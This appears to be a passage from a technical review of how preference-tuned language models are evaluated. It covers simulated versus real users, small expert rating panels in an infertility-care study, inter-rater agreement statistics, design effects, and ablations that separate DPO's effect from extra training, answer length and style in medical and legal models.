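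Simulated users can overstate or understate how well an assistant does with real people, so a team can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions on 18 retail tasks. The assistant had failed every simulated attempt at the hardest tasks but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first gap is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers chose those tasks after all five simulated runs had failed, and a few more runs might have produced some successes. But changing only the model that played the customer also moved the success rate on the full set of retail tasks, from 67.0% to 75.9%.

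The errors also differed between groups. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A company that tested only with simulated customers could therefore miss that its assistant works less well for some real customers.

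Medical simulations have a similar weakness. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people, most of them helped by a chatbot, to work through invented medical scenarios, then repeated the experiment with simulated users. The simulated users identified conditions and chose a course of action more accurately than the people did, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated. One likely reason is that people leave out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely.

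Other medical teams have checked whether simulated patients seem realistic. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) chose GPT-4o as its simulator because it came closest to three physicians who played patients. Physicians know which symptoms matter, however, so they may describe an illness more completely than a patient would. Twenty-two clinicians rated *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, an average of 3.88 out of 5 for clinical fidelity. Even when a simulated patient is convincing, tests that use it may rank two chatbots in the wrong order.

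Some of the evidence is positive. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 450 conversations in which people worked on mathematics problems with one of nine AI tutors and then rated it. The team gave GPT-4o a profile of how each person interacted, including message length and how often they asked for clarification, and had it repeat the conversations. A model judge then rated the tutors. Across 27 combinations of tutor and difficulty level, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings, compared with 0.61 when the simulator had no profiles. However, the people were adult crowd workers who rated the quality of the interaction, not how much they learned. The nine tutors also varied widely in ability, so, as with model judges, the result may not extend to the smaller effect of preference tuning.

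Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, trained a simulator on up to 160,000 sessions with real users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They trained a second model to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, and used its outputs to create preference pairs for improving the simulator with DPO. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, its failure rates with the best simulator correlated at 0.82 with its failure rates with real users, compared with 0.48 when GPT-4o was prompted to simulate users. With only 14 versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.82 correlation runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. Most of the team worked for Ash's developer, which has an interest in the result but also has the real sessions that such a test requires.

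The successful simulators in these two studies drew on records of the people they imitated. A team without such records can't assume that a prompt will work as well.

### Simulation as a first screen

Simulated users are most useful for deciding what to test on people. In *SimulatorArena*, a simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents and a human one $5.33. Simulation also lets a mental-health team look for dangerous replies without exposing anyone in distress to them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also recommend reporting whether the systems rank in the same order in both tests. Simulators can also underestimate success, so a team should read the failed conversations before discarding a system.

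The mathematics tutor is a good candidate for this approach. Scarlatos and colleagues trained versions with five different weightings of the two scores. More weight on predicted correctness generally raised that score and lowered the teaching score, but training on predicted correctness alone did no better than a 75% weight. Comparing all five versions with real students would have been expensive, and the prediction model narrowed the choice to weights of about 50% to 75%. The team could now test one or two of those versions with students to see whether the students can solve the next strawberry problem by themselves.

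## Small panels of expert and lay raters

To get human judgments of a tuned model, teams usually recruit a few people to rate or compare its answers. A panel of specialists can support a second-level claim (experts judge the output better), and it can catch an impossible treatment plan that resembles the reference answer. But specialists' time is expensive, so most panels are small, and a different panel might have reached a different conclusion.

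### Doctors compare fertility treatment plans

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), doctors preferred a different model from the one with the better automatic scores. The study used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. For each patient, a model had to explain its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment, the drug protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose. The 11 possible treatments included standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and ICSI, in which a technician injects a single sperm into each egg.

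The records contained doctors' decisions but not the detailed reasoning behind them. Two doctors therefore prepared sample reasoning for six cases, and a language model used these as a guide to write the rest. The team then compared four versions of an open medical model with eight billion parameters:

- The SFT version learned to imitate the reasoning and the recorded decisions.
- The DPO version started from SFT. The preferred answers contained the recorded decisions, and the rejected answers were the SFT model's own.
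- The GRPO version also started from SFT. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each case, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The score here depended on matching four of the recorded decisions. The diagnosis and the reasoning earned nothing.
- The ICL (in-context learning) version was the SFT model with treatment guidelines added to its prompt.

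The table shows how often each version matched the records, in per cent. For the diagnosis, one correct cause was enough.

| Version | Infertility type | Treatment | Drug protocol | Average of these three | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.57 | 73.81 | 63.70 | 76.69 | 87.45 |
| DPO | 92.20 | 75.03 | 60.90 | 76.04 | 41.29 |
| GRPO | 92.57 | 76.49 | 62.36 | 77.14 | 89.40 |
| ICL | 90.83 | 74.76 | 59.44 | 75.01 | 87.21 |

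The GRPO model's average score is only 0.45 percentage points higher than the SFT model's. On about 820 test records, it got about 22 more treatments right than the SFT model and about 11 more drug protocols wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. To build the dataset for DPO and GRPO, they also ran the SFT model on both training and test records, and they don't say whether they excluded the test records afterward. If they didn't, they may have trained the GRPO model on some of the test cases.

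DPO did slightly worse than SFT on average, and much worse on diagnosis. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferred and rejected answers shared so much text that the useful differences were diluted. In 300 of the 1,678 pairs, the SFT model had already chosen the recorded treatment and drug protocol, so DPO trained it against an answer that got both right.

Doctors then reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They rated the SFT and GRPO answers, then chose the best of three, the third being based on the original physician's decision. They chose SFT in 51.2% of comparisons, GRPO in 26.2% and the original decision in 22.7%. Their ratings were much closer:

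| Doctors' assessment | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of the treatment plan (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Hallucination, meaning irrelevant or invented information | 18.6% | 15.0% |

The differences in reasoning and feasibility were statistically significant but small. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, was 0.22 for reasoning and 0.25 for feasibility, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. After correction for testing three qualities, the p-values were 0.048 and 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Both would have risen above 0.05 if the correction had also covered hallucination, for which the difference was not significant.

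The doctors never saw an answer from the DPO version. The study therefore provides evidence about reinforcement learning that rewards matching the records, but not about how doctors judge a preference-tuned model.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many doctors took part or how closely they agreed. The percentages could come from six doctors who each judged all 100 cases, or from two doctors who made 172 choices between them.

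### What the doctors may have rewarded

Liu and colleagues call the result an "alignment paradox" because training raised accuracy but lowered doctors' trust. They argue that because GRPO rewarded only the final decisions, the reasoning could get worse without lowering the score. The SFT model had learned to imitate the reasoning as well as the decisions, so its explanations stayed closer to what doctors expect.

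Alternatively, the doctors may have favored the more persuasive explanation. Both models chose the recorded treatment in at least half of the test records, so in many comparisons the doctors probably saw the same treatment three times and had to choose based on the other decisions or the explanation. They preferred SFT overall even though they found more hallucinations in its answers and no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. SFT's higher feasibility rating is some evidence that its plans were better, but a clear explanation can also make an ordinary plan look more feasible.

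"Accuracy" here means agreement with the original physicians, whose decisions the panel chose least often, so there may be no paradox. Liu and colleagues note that several drug protocols can suit the same patient, so other doctors might not prefer the model that matched the records slightly more often.

The low score for the original decisions is also hard to interpret. The records didn't include full reasoning, so the third answer either lacked an explanation or had one written by a language model. Doctors could have immediately recognised an answer that lacked an explanation, and if a model wrote the explanation, they weren't comparing the models with a physician's own account.

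The team could separate these possibilities by showing doctors the decisions alone, then showing the same decisions with the explanations swapped. If the doctors no longer favored SFT in the first test, and favored whichever decisions came with SFT's explanations in the second, they were responding to the explanations. Their preference would still have some value, since a doctor who has to check a recommendation needs to understand the reasons for it. But it would be weak evidence that patients would receive better treatment, and a persuasive explanation of a bad plan could do harm.

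### Measuring agreement between raters

If raters often disagree about the same answer, the average may depend heavily on who was on the panel. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts that figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater used each rating as often as they actually did but judged independently.

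Suppose two people compare 100 pairs of replies from the furniture shop's models and agree on 80. If each prefers the tuned model half the time, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each prefers it 80% of the time, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa falls to 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.38. Kappa can therefore be low even when raters seldom disagree, because one-sided verdicts give raters few chances to show they can tell good replies from bad ones.

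Liu, Long and colleagues raise this problem in a companion study, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026). Two doctors rated model-written reasoning for 200 cases, and most of their scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. The team calculated a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, but relied mainly on "adjacent agreement", or how often the two doctors' scores were within one point of each other. Adjacent agreement ranged from 88% to 100%.

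Adjacent agreement can be high even when raters aren't paying attention. Suppose two doctors ignore the text and independently give a 3 in 10% of cases, a 4 in 50% and a 5 in 40%. They will differ by two points only when one gives a 3 and the other a 5, which happens 8% of the time. Their adjacent agreement is 92%, although their kappa is 0. When scores are this bunched, a team learns little from either statistic and would learn more by asking the doctors which of two answers is better.

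Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It is defined as:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For scores from 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, which counts a 1 and a 5 as 16 times as far apart as a 4 and a 5. By convention, values of 0.80 or more are considered reliable, and values from 0.667 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

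Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic despite the similar name. It measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it ignores a constant gap between raters. Suppose one rater gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical scores | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa (unweighted) | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.71 |
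| Cronbach's alpha | 1.00 |

The constant gap between the raters' scores doesn't matter if the shop only wants to rank the replies. But if it wants to send only replies that score at least 4, the raters would approve different ones.

Cronbach's alpha also rises with the number of raters, even if they agree no more closely, as Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) explain in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. For raters with equally spread scores and an average correlation of $r$, its value for $k$ raters is:

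$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With an average correlation of 0.3 between raters, three raters give an alpha of 0.56 and thirty give 0.93. Wang and Ge's hotel study exceeded an alpha of 0.7, which for three raters corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.44.

The reliability of a panel's average rating is useful to know, but it shouldn't be reported as agreement between individual raters. The average is usually more reliable than one person's rating because averaging cancels out some of the differences between raters. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a study of ratings of language learners' responses, reliability was 0.69 for one human rater and 0.87 for the average of three.

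Raters can also disagree because their preferences differ, not because one of them has made an error. When Kramer and colleagues had students rate 200 photographs of faces, personal taste explained about as much of the variation in trustworthiness ratings as shared taste did. Two people may disagree about the reply to the cracked wardrobe door complaint because one values the apology and the other wants to see the refund first. Training them to use the same rubric would raise kappa but hide a real difference among the shop's customers.

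### How much 150 judgments are worth

When three raters each judge the same 50 cases, they produce 150 judgments, but these aren't independent. If a case suits the tuned model, all three raters will probably prefer the model's answer. The within-case correlation, $\rho$, measures how much more alike judgments of the same case are than judgments of different cases. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if raters always agree about each case.

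For $m$ judgments per case, statisticians divide the total by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With three raters and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 150 judgments are equivalent to 75 independent ones. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/75}$, or about 11 percentage points. A team that ignored the correlation would report 8 points and treat a win rate of 60% as clear evidence that the tuned model is better, even though the correct interval, about 49% to 71%, includes 50%.

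The loss of effective sample size can be much larger when each item has many responses. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The within-prompt correlation was only 0.258, but with 20 responses per prompt the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

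With a correlation of 0.5, different arrangements would give the furniture shop these margins:

| Cases | Raters per case | Judgments | Equivalent independent judgments | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | 8 points |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 75 | 11 points |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 27 | 19 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 | 10 points |

Adding raters soon stops helping if the shop still has only 50 complaints. Even thousands of raters would provide the equivalent of at most 50 / 0.5 = 100 independent judgments.

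The same calculation applies to the infertility study. In the worst case, the doctors always agreed with one another, so their choices on 100 cases count as only 100 independent judgments. SFT's lead of 25 percentage points over GRPO would then have a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases the team selected. The calculation doesn't show whether other doctors would have made the same choices.

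### From one panel to other raters

The margin of 11 points accounts for variation between cases but assumes the same three raters. Suppose that, of 50 pairs, one rater prefers the tuned model in 40, another in 30 and the third in 20. Their win rates are 80%, 60% and 40%, which average 60%. If the three are a random sample of all possible raters, the standard error of that average is 20 / √3, or 11.5 points. With only three raters, the 95% margin is 4.3 times the standard error, or about 50 points, so the true average among all raters could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

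Raters who agree more closely would give a smaller margin, but three colleagues who trained together may agree with one another and still differ from everyone else. Some versions of the intraclass correlation, another common measure of agreement, treat raters as a random sample. *How Far Are We?* (2026), for instance, uses a version that treats its judges as a sample from a wider population of qualified experts. Using a formula that assumes such a sample doesn't make a panel representative.

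A team can instead limit its conclusion to the people it asked. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* used a panel of three language models as judges, and the reliability of their scores rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the calculation treated them as the only judges of interest. The higher figure is valid only for claims about how those three models scored the answers. Similarly, a team that asked two doctors can report that those two preferred the SFT answers, but not that doctors in general do.

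Results can also look more significant than they are if the analysis ignores that each rater judged many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using ratings from 123 people, who each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. One model matched the human ratings as well as possible, and the team made the other worse by randomly changing some of its responses.

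With 5,000 simulated ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when new raters rated each conversation and 0.045 when the same raters rated throughout. In another dataset, a different group of people rated each batch of 20 social-media comments. Accounting for these groups raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Publishing each rater's results separately lets readers see whether one person drove the average. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) does this for a blinded comparison of simulated consultations. Four raters scored overlapping sets of cases and rated the AI above the human in 25 of 28, 25 of 30, 26 of 26 and 31 of 31 cases. If raters were equally likely to lean either way, four would all lean the same way one time in eight,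 so their agreement alone is weak evidence. But each rater favoured the AI by a wide margin, which makes it more plausible that a fifth would too.

### More cases or more raters

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for planning a comparison. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$ at the usual significance level, a team needs about $2.63/(p-0.5)^2$ independent judgments, not counting ties. The last column applies the design effect of 2 from the earlier example:

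| True win rate | Independent judgments needed | Cases needed with three raters each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 44 |
| 60% | 263 | 175 |
| 56% | 731 | 487 |

A panel of three raters and 50 cases can detect a large improvement but will often miss a modest one. Lee stresses that an inconclusive result doesn't show that two models are equally good. Lee also suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but the estimate is rough. With 50 judgments, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a measured 56% could come from a true rate of 50% or 65%.

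Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more cases or more raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares studies that collected one rating per document with studies that collected two ratings for half as many documents. System rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document. The paper's data included only three ratings per item, too few to test large panels.

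Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations based on ratings of toxicity, safety and similar qualities and reached a different conclusion. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even datasets chosen for having several ratings per item had too few.

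The results are easier to reconcile given what each team wanted to measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant or asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. They recommend more items when the aim is to match the majority's verdict, and more raters per item when the range of opinion matters.

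The furniture shop might need both many different complaints and many raters for each reply. To measure the overall win rate, it should use as many different complaints as it can. But a small panel can easily approve a reply that would offend hundreds of customers. If one customer in ten would find a reply insulting, there is a 73% chance that none of three raters drawn at random from the customers would object to it, compared with 35% for ten raters and 4% for thirty.

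Spreading the work among more people also helps. If the shop can collect 150 judgments to estimate a win rate, it could have 30 people judge five different pairs each, instead of having three people judge the same 50. It would need to give some pairs to more than one person to measure agreement. Stable results across a population can require far more people. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, the ranking typically became stable with 100 to 200 raters.

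### Recruitment and blinding

Tam and colleagues found that many medical studies do not report whether raters were blinded, but the companion infertility study describes its procedure clearly. Its two raters each had more than ten years' experience and worked in separate clinical teams. They scored ten cases together to agree on how to interpret the criteria, then rated the rest independently. The team removed the names of the models and methods and shuffled the answers separately for each doctor.

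Both doctors worked at the same medical centre, and the team recruited them through an internal research network. Colleagues may share habits that doctors elsewhere don't, which matters in fertility treatment because the choice of drug protocol varies with physicians' preferences. A panel from several hospitals would test whether the verdict depends on local practice.

Removing labels doesn't help if raters can recognise an answer by its style. The risk is greater when researchers rate their own model, as the JurisMA team may have done. A rater who wrote the rule that good replies must mention both missed deliveries will probably notice which reply follows it. Teams can recruit raters who had no part in creating the training data, then ask them to guess the source of each answer after rating it. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding failed.

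Expertise matters most when an error looks reasonable. In one case from the companion study, a couple needed genetic testing of their embryos. With weaker prompts, the model recommended conventional IVF because the man's sperm was normal. A lay rater would have no reason to object to this explanation, but such testing requires ICSI to prevent stray DNA from contaminating the sample.

A model judge might miss the problem too. Across all 200 cases, the two doctors rated the reasoning's logical clarity at an average of 4.56 for the best prompt and 4.18 for a prompt without examples. The difference was statistically significant, so even a panel of two detected the improvement. GPT-4o used the same criteria and gave the reasoning from both prompts 4.00.

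Lay raters are better suited to questions that don't require specialist knowledge, such as whether they understood an explanation or what they would do after reading it. A doctor may find "controlled ovarian stimulation" clear and not notice that a patient wouldn't.

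## Controlled comparisons that isolate the effect of preference tuning

Preference tuning exposes a model to new material, often written by a stronger model, and may change the length of its answers. Either effect could lead a panel to prefer the tuned model to its untuned base, even if the preferences themselves made no difference. Researchers run ablations to find out which part of a method caused an improvement. They remove or replace one part, keep everything else the same, and measure how the score changes.

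Suppose the furniture shop's SFT model writes an acceptable reply to 60% of test complaints, and DPO raises this to 70%. The team then trains the original SFT model for just as long on the preferred replies alone, which raises the figure from 60% to 68%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require any comparisons between replies.

### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | How it could help the shop's tuned model | Comparison that tests it |
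|---|---|---|
| New data or more training | The model saw thousands more complaints | SFT on the preferred answers alone, from the same starting model |
| Distillation | The model learned to copy a stronger model that wrote the preferred replies | The same SFT comparison |
| A side effect of running DPO | Any set of pairs would have changed the model in the same way | The same pairs with shuffled labels |
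| Length | Judges like long replies, or short ones | Training pairs or test answers of equal length |
| A weak baseline | The untuned model had a poor prompt or was out of date | A current model with a good prompt |

The SFT comparison matters because DPO can amount to the same thing as SFT. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that would result if training minimised the DPO loss perfectly:

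$$p(y) \propto q(y)\left(\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

As before, $p$ is the tuned model and $q$ is the reference model. $w(y)$ and $l(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ among the preferred and the rejected answers to the prompt. If the reference model wrote the rejected answers, then $l = q$, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $p = w$. The tuned model then writes like whoever wrote the preferred answers, which is also the goal of SFT on those answers.

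With a smaller $\beta$, the two methods diverge. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an answer that is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Real training produces a much smaller change in the same direction, whether the preferred answers stand out for accuracy, warmth or brevity.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a deliberately trivial preference for bold section headings. They trained a small Llama model in several ways and counted the headings in its answers:

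| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, while DPO made it add more and more until nearly every word was a heading. In the two controls, shown in the last two rows, the effect reversed when the preference was reversed and disappeared when the preferred and rejected responses no longer differed, so the preference must have caused the change.

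For most qualities, researchers can assign the preference labels at random, because they can't set the difference to exactly zero. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), researchers took two correct answers to each question and labelled one "preferred" at random. Every DPO model started from the same SFT model, which had already trained on all the answers in the pairs, so none benefited from seeing new text.

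*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models on human-written answers weighted by people's preferences. For comparison, it trained others with the weights shuffled at random among answers to the same prompt. It used ten shuffles in each of four settings because a single shuffled run could do badly by chance. The real preferences widened the margin between better and worse answers more than any of the 40 shuffled versions did. If the preferences made no difference, they would have had a 1 in 11 chance of coming first in a given setting.

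Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer often contains more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. The team generated new outputs to reverse the lengths and asked the same annotators to judge again, but acknowledges that even this can't separate a preference for length from a judgment of quality. Matching lengths is easier when building the training pairs, though *Empathy by Design* did the opposite.

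A weak baseline can make any kind of training look effective. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared models given extra training on medical text with the general models they came from. When the researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately, most medical models did no better than the general ones. A companion paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), reports that more of them appeared significantly better when the prompt suited only the medical model. These models are now old and weren't preference-tuned, but a team that writes its test prompt while developing a tuned model can easily make the same mistake.

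### Nine versions of DPO and one SFT control

Kim and colleagues ran the SFT comparison for two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They took 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data and used them both for SFT and to build pairs for nine versions of DPO. They then tested the models on questions about X-rays, tissue slides and other medical images:

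| | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 38.7% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 41.0% | 51.9% |
| Accuracy after DPO (range of nine versions) | 39.0–42.0% | 49.6–53.2% |
| DPO versions that beat SFT | 3 | 4 |

All 18 DPO models beat their untuned base, so a comparison with the base alone would have shown an improvement for any of the nine methods. Only seven of the 18 beat SFT, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gains may come mostly from additional training. GPT-4.1, a general model, scored 58.1% on the same questions, so a hospital choosing a system in 2025 would have had little reason to pick any of the tuned models.

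However, their expert review is more favourable to DPO. Two experts examined 40 image captions and 40 chest X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. One version was trained with DPO to prefer the stored answers over copies that GPT-4o had rewritten with false details. It severely misread the image in 20 of the 40 captions, compared with 34 for the SFT version, a gap too large to attribute to chance. For the X-ray reports, the figures were 23 and 31.

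Both versions were trained on the same stored answers, so the false copies probably caused the difference between them. On the image questions, however, the two versions scored almost the same, at 41.3% and 41.0%. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a shift from severe errors to minor ones, and minor errors did become more common. Such a shift would still be an improvement for patients, but it did not show up in the accuracy score.

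The team then built pairs around the mistakes they had seen. GPT-4o changed only a decisive word in the stored answer, such as "right" to "left", and kept the length and tone the same. DPO on 10,000 such pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy to 45.5%, well above SFT and all nine earlier versions. Because the lengths match, answer length can't explain the gain. But the team selected the new training examples by searching for relevant keywords and doesn't report SFT on the preferred answers from this new set, so some of the gain may come from better-chosen examples.

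### Style or clinical correctness

DPO can teach a model the wrong thing when the preferred answer is a stored one and the rejected answer is the model's own output. Stored medical answers tend to be short, while models write long explanations, so the model can learn to tell the two apart by length without learning any medicine. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that a model trained on such pairs copied the length of the stored answers. It got better at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one, without a matching improvement in medical accuracy.

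To test whether style was responsible, they kept the loss the same and changed only how the answers in each pair were written. These are the results for HuatuoGPT-Vision on two sets of questions about medical images:

| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer preferred to the model's own output | 56.64% | 57.42% |
| Both answers in the short style of the stored answers | 62.11% | 61.20% |
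| Both answers in the model's own style | 63.62% | 58.09% |

Matching the style added 5 to 7 percentage points on SLAKE and 1 to 4 on VQA-RAD. With unmatched pairs, accuracy on open-ended questions was 47.77% on SLAKE, almost the same as the untuned model's 47.49%, and fell from 40.53% to 38.94% on VQA-RAD. A team that used only unmatched pairs might have concluded that preference tuning doesn't work for open-ended questions, even though the pairs caused the poor results.

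The researchers also looked at which words DPO had affected. For each word in a correct chest X-ray report, they calculated $\log(p/q)$, which measures how much more probable training had made the word. They then recorded which of three tuned models had raised the probability of the medical words most. Standard DPO did so in 14.0% of reports, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. It raised the probability of the other words most in 36.2% of reports, so it hadn't simply changed less overall. These figures only compare the three models, so they don't show what share of DPO's total effect fell on medical words.

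The team's method, FIRE-MPO, came first on medical words in 59.0% of reports. It combines style-matched pairs with a loss that rewards only the words that differ. To measure the effect of each part, the team trained every kind of pair with every loss. On SLAKE, standard DPO with pairs in the stored answers' style scored 62.0%. Changing only the pairs raised this to 64.3%, changing only the loss raised it to 63.8%, and changing both raised it to 68.1%. The combined gain of 6.1 percentage points exceeded the 4.1-point sum of the separate gains, which testing each change alone would not have shown.

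One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both helped to build the preference pairs, by judging whether the model's answers were correct, and graded the test. It was given the correct answer each time, which limits the potential for bias, particularly on yes-or-no questions.

### A wider margin, and an ablation without the key control

Multiple-choice tests can remove the effect of style because both answers in a pair can be equally short. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train *MedLLM*, a very small medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, to prefer the correct option to each incorrect one. The average gap between the log probabilities of correct and incorrect options grew from 0.1037 to 0.5403, which means the correct option went from being about 1.1 times as probable as an incorrect one to about 1.7 times. But average accuracy on four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

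The margin can grow without any new correct answers because the model picks whichever option is most probable. Suppose it has a margin of +0.3 on one question and −0.1 on another, so it gets the first right and the second wrong. If training raises the first margin to +1.2 and leaves the second unchanged, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.55, but the model still gets only one of the two right. DPO trains the model to widen this margin, so a wider margin is evidence only that the training worked as designed.

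Rahman and colleagues reasonably conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make. Even the small gain in accuracy may not be due to the preference comparisons, since the DPO model received up to 2,000 additional training steps and the SFT model didn't receive the same number. The largest gain was on the medical questions from MMLU, a general test, where accuracy rose from 29.7% to 32.4% according to the results tables. Rahman and colleagues describe this change as a slight fall in the text, but the averages they report are consistent with the rise in the tables.

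*IIMedGPT* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had better preference data, because medical postgraduates and doctors annotated it. They judged answers on safety, professionalism and fluency, in that order, for 10,000 samples from the original training data and 5,000 new ones. In an ablation, the paper compares the model before and after DPO and reports improvement on all three qualities.

That comparison doesn't rule out most of the rival explanations. The DPO stage added new data, and the team didn't try SFT on the preferred answers. GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency by much the same criteria the annotators had used, though doctors judged safety. Zhang and colleagues write that they paid particular attention to changes in answer length, but they don't say in the text how the length changed or report results for answers of similar length. If the tuned model wrote longer answers, GPT-4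 may have preferred them for their length.

### When preference tuning lowered legal accuracy

An ablation can also show that preference tuning did harm. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Taiwanese law, then tried two kinds of preference tuning, DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). ORPO adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss if the model doesn't give the preferred answer higher odds than the rejected one, and it needs no reference model. The preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was the model's own output.

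| Task | SFT | After ORPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and judicial exam questions | 28.55% | 25.38% | 24.47% |
| Law journal questions | 33.47% | 29.34% | 28.51% |
| Conclusions of legal symposia | 53.07% | 45.67% | 43.94% |

Both methods lowered accuracy on all three tasks. On the exam questions, the DPO model did no better than guessing among the four options. On the symposia, where judges debate a disputed point of law, DPO lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. DPO also made a model's actions less accurate in a customer-support workflow, so the effect isn't unique to legal questions.

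Chen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: how they formed the pairs, too little variety in the data, and poorly chosen settings. The first is plausible because the SFT model must sometimes have been right. Unless the team removed those cases, the pairs trained the model against correct answers, as happened in the infertility study. The third is also plausible because the team set $\beta$ to 0.01 for DPO, which makes the exponent in Pan and colleagues' formula 100 and lets the model move very far from its starting point. The team tried only one way of forming the pairs, so the results don't show that preference tuning is unsuitable for law.

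### Where preference tuning beat SFT

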